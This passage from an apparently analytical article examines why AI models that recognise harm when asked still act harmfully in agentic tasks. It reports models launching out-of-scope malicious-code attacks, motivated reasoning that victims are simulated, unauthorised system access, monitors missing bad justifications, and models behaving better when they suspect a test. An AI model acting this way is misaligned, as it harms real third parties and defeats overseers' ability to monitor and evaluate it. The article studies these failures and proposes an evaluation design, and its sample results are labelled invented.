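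This comes close to counting against the optimistic view of safety training, that better recognition of harm should produce better conduct. The model recognised the harm when asked but did not hold back. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often continued in situations where they said that doing so would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 never did. The size of the gap between answer and action depended on the question, though. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

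In a further variant, the researchers added a section to the summary that explicitly forbade the attack, and Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 runs. That is still too many, but the model mostly obeyed the written prohibition. Without that section, it had failed to infer the prohibition from facts whose significance it could explain when asked.

### Knowing a norm and acting on it

A model that judges an issue correctly when asked about it directly may still not make that judgement while working on another task. Depending on the model, 11 to 57 per cent of the runs that continued the attack contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. In most of the others, the issue may never have come up. People can also do something without thinking about whether it is wrong, then readily agree that it is when asked.

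In some runs, the model considered whether it might harm someone and found a reason to carry on. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for believing that the maintainer was simulated. In 90 per cent of its answers to this question, Mythos 5 cited as evidence a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, which human programmers commonly have. It also argued that dates in 2026 showed the world was artificial, although the year was 2026. Every argument the researchers classed as invalid supported the conclusion that would let the task continue. They call this a form of motivated reasoning and suspect that training had favoured models that reach whatever conclusion helps them finish the task.

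That explanation is plausible, but they acknowledge that it is indirect because they lacked details of the training. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* at least shows that the pressure exists. Even when only a quarter of the training problems rewarded breaking a rule, further training on work alone led its small model to break the rule for profit in 98 per cent of restricted test runs on one task. The problem also affects oversight, because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning may accept a bad justification. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its own monitor would probably have missed an earlier incident for this reason.

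Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. Believing false instructions is a different and more excusable mistake than continuing after 16 corrections.

The replay began in the middle of a plan, just before the harmful step, and agents often carry on with a plan when they should drop it. The earlier experiments on task insensitivity found this even with ordinary household chores. The replay therefore can't rule out that Mythos 5 would also have ignored a new fact that merely made its plan pointless. Repeating the replay with clarifications about a harmless obstacle would show how much of the persistence was specific to ethics.

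### Whether newer models improved or noticed the test

Because replaying one incident tests only one situation, Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated security challenges, each with a tempting target outside the permitted scope. They measured how often models tried to deliver malicious code to that target, and used the models' reasoning to work out why the models stopped when they did.

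| Model | Attempted delivery (%) | Main stated reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | Out of scope or harmful |
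| GPT-5.5 | 0 | Practical obstacles |

The last two models have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it found no workable way to continue, so its zero is weak evidence of what it would do with more ability or an easier target. The figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs ran out of memory before the time limit.

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 did far better, which could mean that the company's safety training now carries over to this kind of work. But they were also much more likely to suspect a test than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of its runs and correctly identified the purpose 45 per cent of the time when asked afterwards. The newer models scored much higher on both measures. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better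 alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about how much of the improvement better training explains. On the published figures, AISI's caution seems right, because the models' behaviour and their suspicion of tests changed together and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it would be in real use, because a model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack in the belief that no one can be hurt. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10 per cent for the rest. The researchers therefore left GPT-6 Astra out of the main replay analysis and treat its 32 per cent result with caution.

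However, a model's belief that its situation isn't real is a poor excuse for bad conduct if models also believe this in real situations. OpenAI found such reasoning in 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic, according to Järviniemi and colleagues. They recommend treating bad conduct in a simulation as important evidence even when the model has called it a simulation. Good conduct deserves less weight when a model suspects that its alignment is being tested, because the suspicion gives it a reason to behave well.

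### Examples and reasons

If safety training on examples teaches a model only what those examples have in common, teaching it the reasons for a rule might help it recognise new cases. Developers have moved in this direction. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude explains the thinking behind its rules. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* sets out five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI argues that more capable models need judgement where instructions run out, and it is exploring ways to train models to understand why the principles matter.

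These documents describe what the companies hope to achieve, but evidence that it works is still limited. Schoen and colleagues' training used written principles and carried over to many new scenarios, whereas the penalty in *Shortcuts and Boundaries* came without reasons and stopped helping on a sufficiently different task. But the first study used much larger models that often suspected they were being tested, and the second used a single small model, so we can't conclude that giving reasons made the difference. OpenAI's experiments with documents about well-behaved AI, described earlier, also call for caution because their effects faded in realistic agent tasks.

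The replay showed that Mythos 5 could already explain, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and exceed its task, so more instruction in why harming strangers is wrong would seem to add little. For these reasons to help, training probably has to make models use them in the middle of long tasks, when a plan is working and nobody has asked an ethical question.

The team experiments support the same conclusion, although they changed instructions rather than training. On the sepsis task, the written safety specification raised scores by 15 points but did not make agents more likely to test the whole program or discover its failures. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it only made individual decisions more cautious. Agents checked more when checking was one agent's job.

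A fair comparison would train copies of one model on the same examples, with the reasons included for some copies and an equal amount of unrelated text for the others. It should then test them on cases where the rule and its reason lead to different actions. For instance, the examples might all teach an office agent not to open a colleague's mailbox, for privacy reasons. A model that has learned the reason should also leave a folder of medical notes alone, though no example mentions one, and should open the mailbox when the colleague has asked it to. If a model has learned only the pattern, it would probably get both cases wrong.

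### A design for measuring the safety gap

For the earlier example of the colleague's mailbox, a better measurement would use two versions of the chatbot conversation and two of the scheduling task. Each pair would differ only in whether the colleague has agreed.

The comprehension check runs in a separate copy of the situation, as in AISI's replay, so that the question can't alert the agent whose behaviour is being tested. It should use several wordings, since AISI's results changed with the question. Two other conditions control for capability. In one, the agent has permission to use the mailbox, which shows whether it can use it at all. This would have exposed the problem with GPT-5.5's score of zero. In the other, the agent learns midway that the calendar in the mailbox is out of date, so a competent agent should drop the plan for purely practical reasons.

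Invented results might look like this:

| Measure | Conversation (%) | Agent task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the mailbox alone without permission | 98 | 70 |
| Uses it, or helps to, with permission | 96 | 95 |
| Recognises the privacy problem when asked | 99 | 96 |
| Drops the plan when the calendar is out of date | – | 94 |

The safety gap is 28 points. In the agent task, 30 runs in 100 are unsafe. Failure to recognise the problem could explain at most 4 of these, and inability to change plans at most 6. In the other runs, at least 20, the agent apparently could have recognised the problem and changed its plan but did not.

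To tell whether safety training failed to carry over, evaluators also need to test the same model from before that training. Suppose the earlier version left the mailbox alone in 60 per cent of conversations and 32 per cent of agent tasks, and training then added 38 points in both settings. The 28-point gap was there from the start, as it nearly was in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, because the agent task is more tempting. If the earlier version had instead left the mailbox alone in 68 per cent of agent tasks, training would have added only 2 points there, and the gap would be good evidence of poor transfer. Outsiders seldom have access to the earlier version or know which formats the training covered, so developers would have to make this comparison themselves or let independent evaluators do it.

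Researchers also need to vary test awareness separately. They could run every case with more and fewer signs of a test, for example by replacing an empty office network with one that has years of ordinary files, and record how often the model writes that it suspects a test. If unsafe conduct becomes more common as the signs disappear, the rate in the most realistic version is the better forecast, though it may still be too low. Discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test would not solve the problem, because the model may have been most careful in those runs, and it can suspect a test without writing it down.

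Distinguishing an unsafe rate of 2 per cent from one of 5 per cent takes about 590 independent runs in each condition. Using the same office scenario for all of them would be a mistake. Repeated runs of one scenario show how consistently a model behaves in it, as AISI's 25 runs at each level did for Mythos 5, but a claim about unfamiliar settings in general requires evidence from many different settings.
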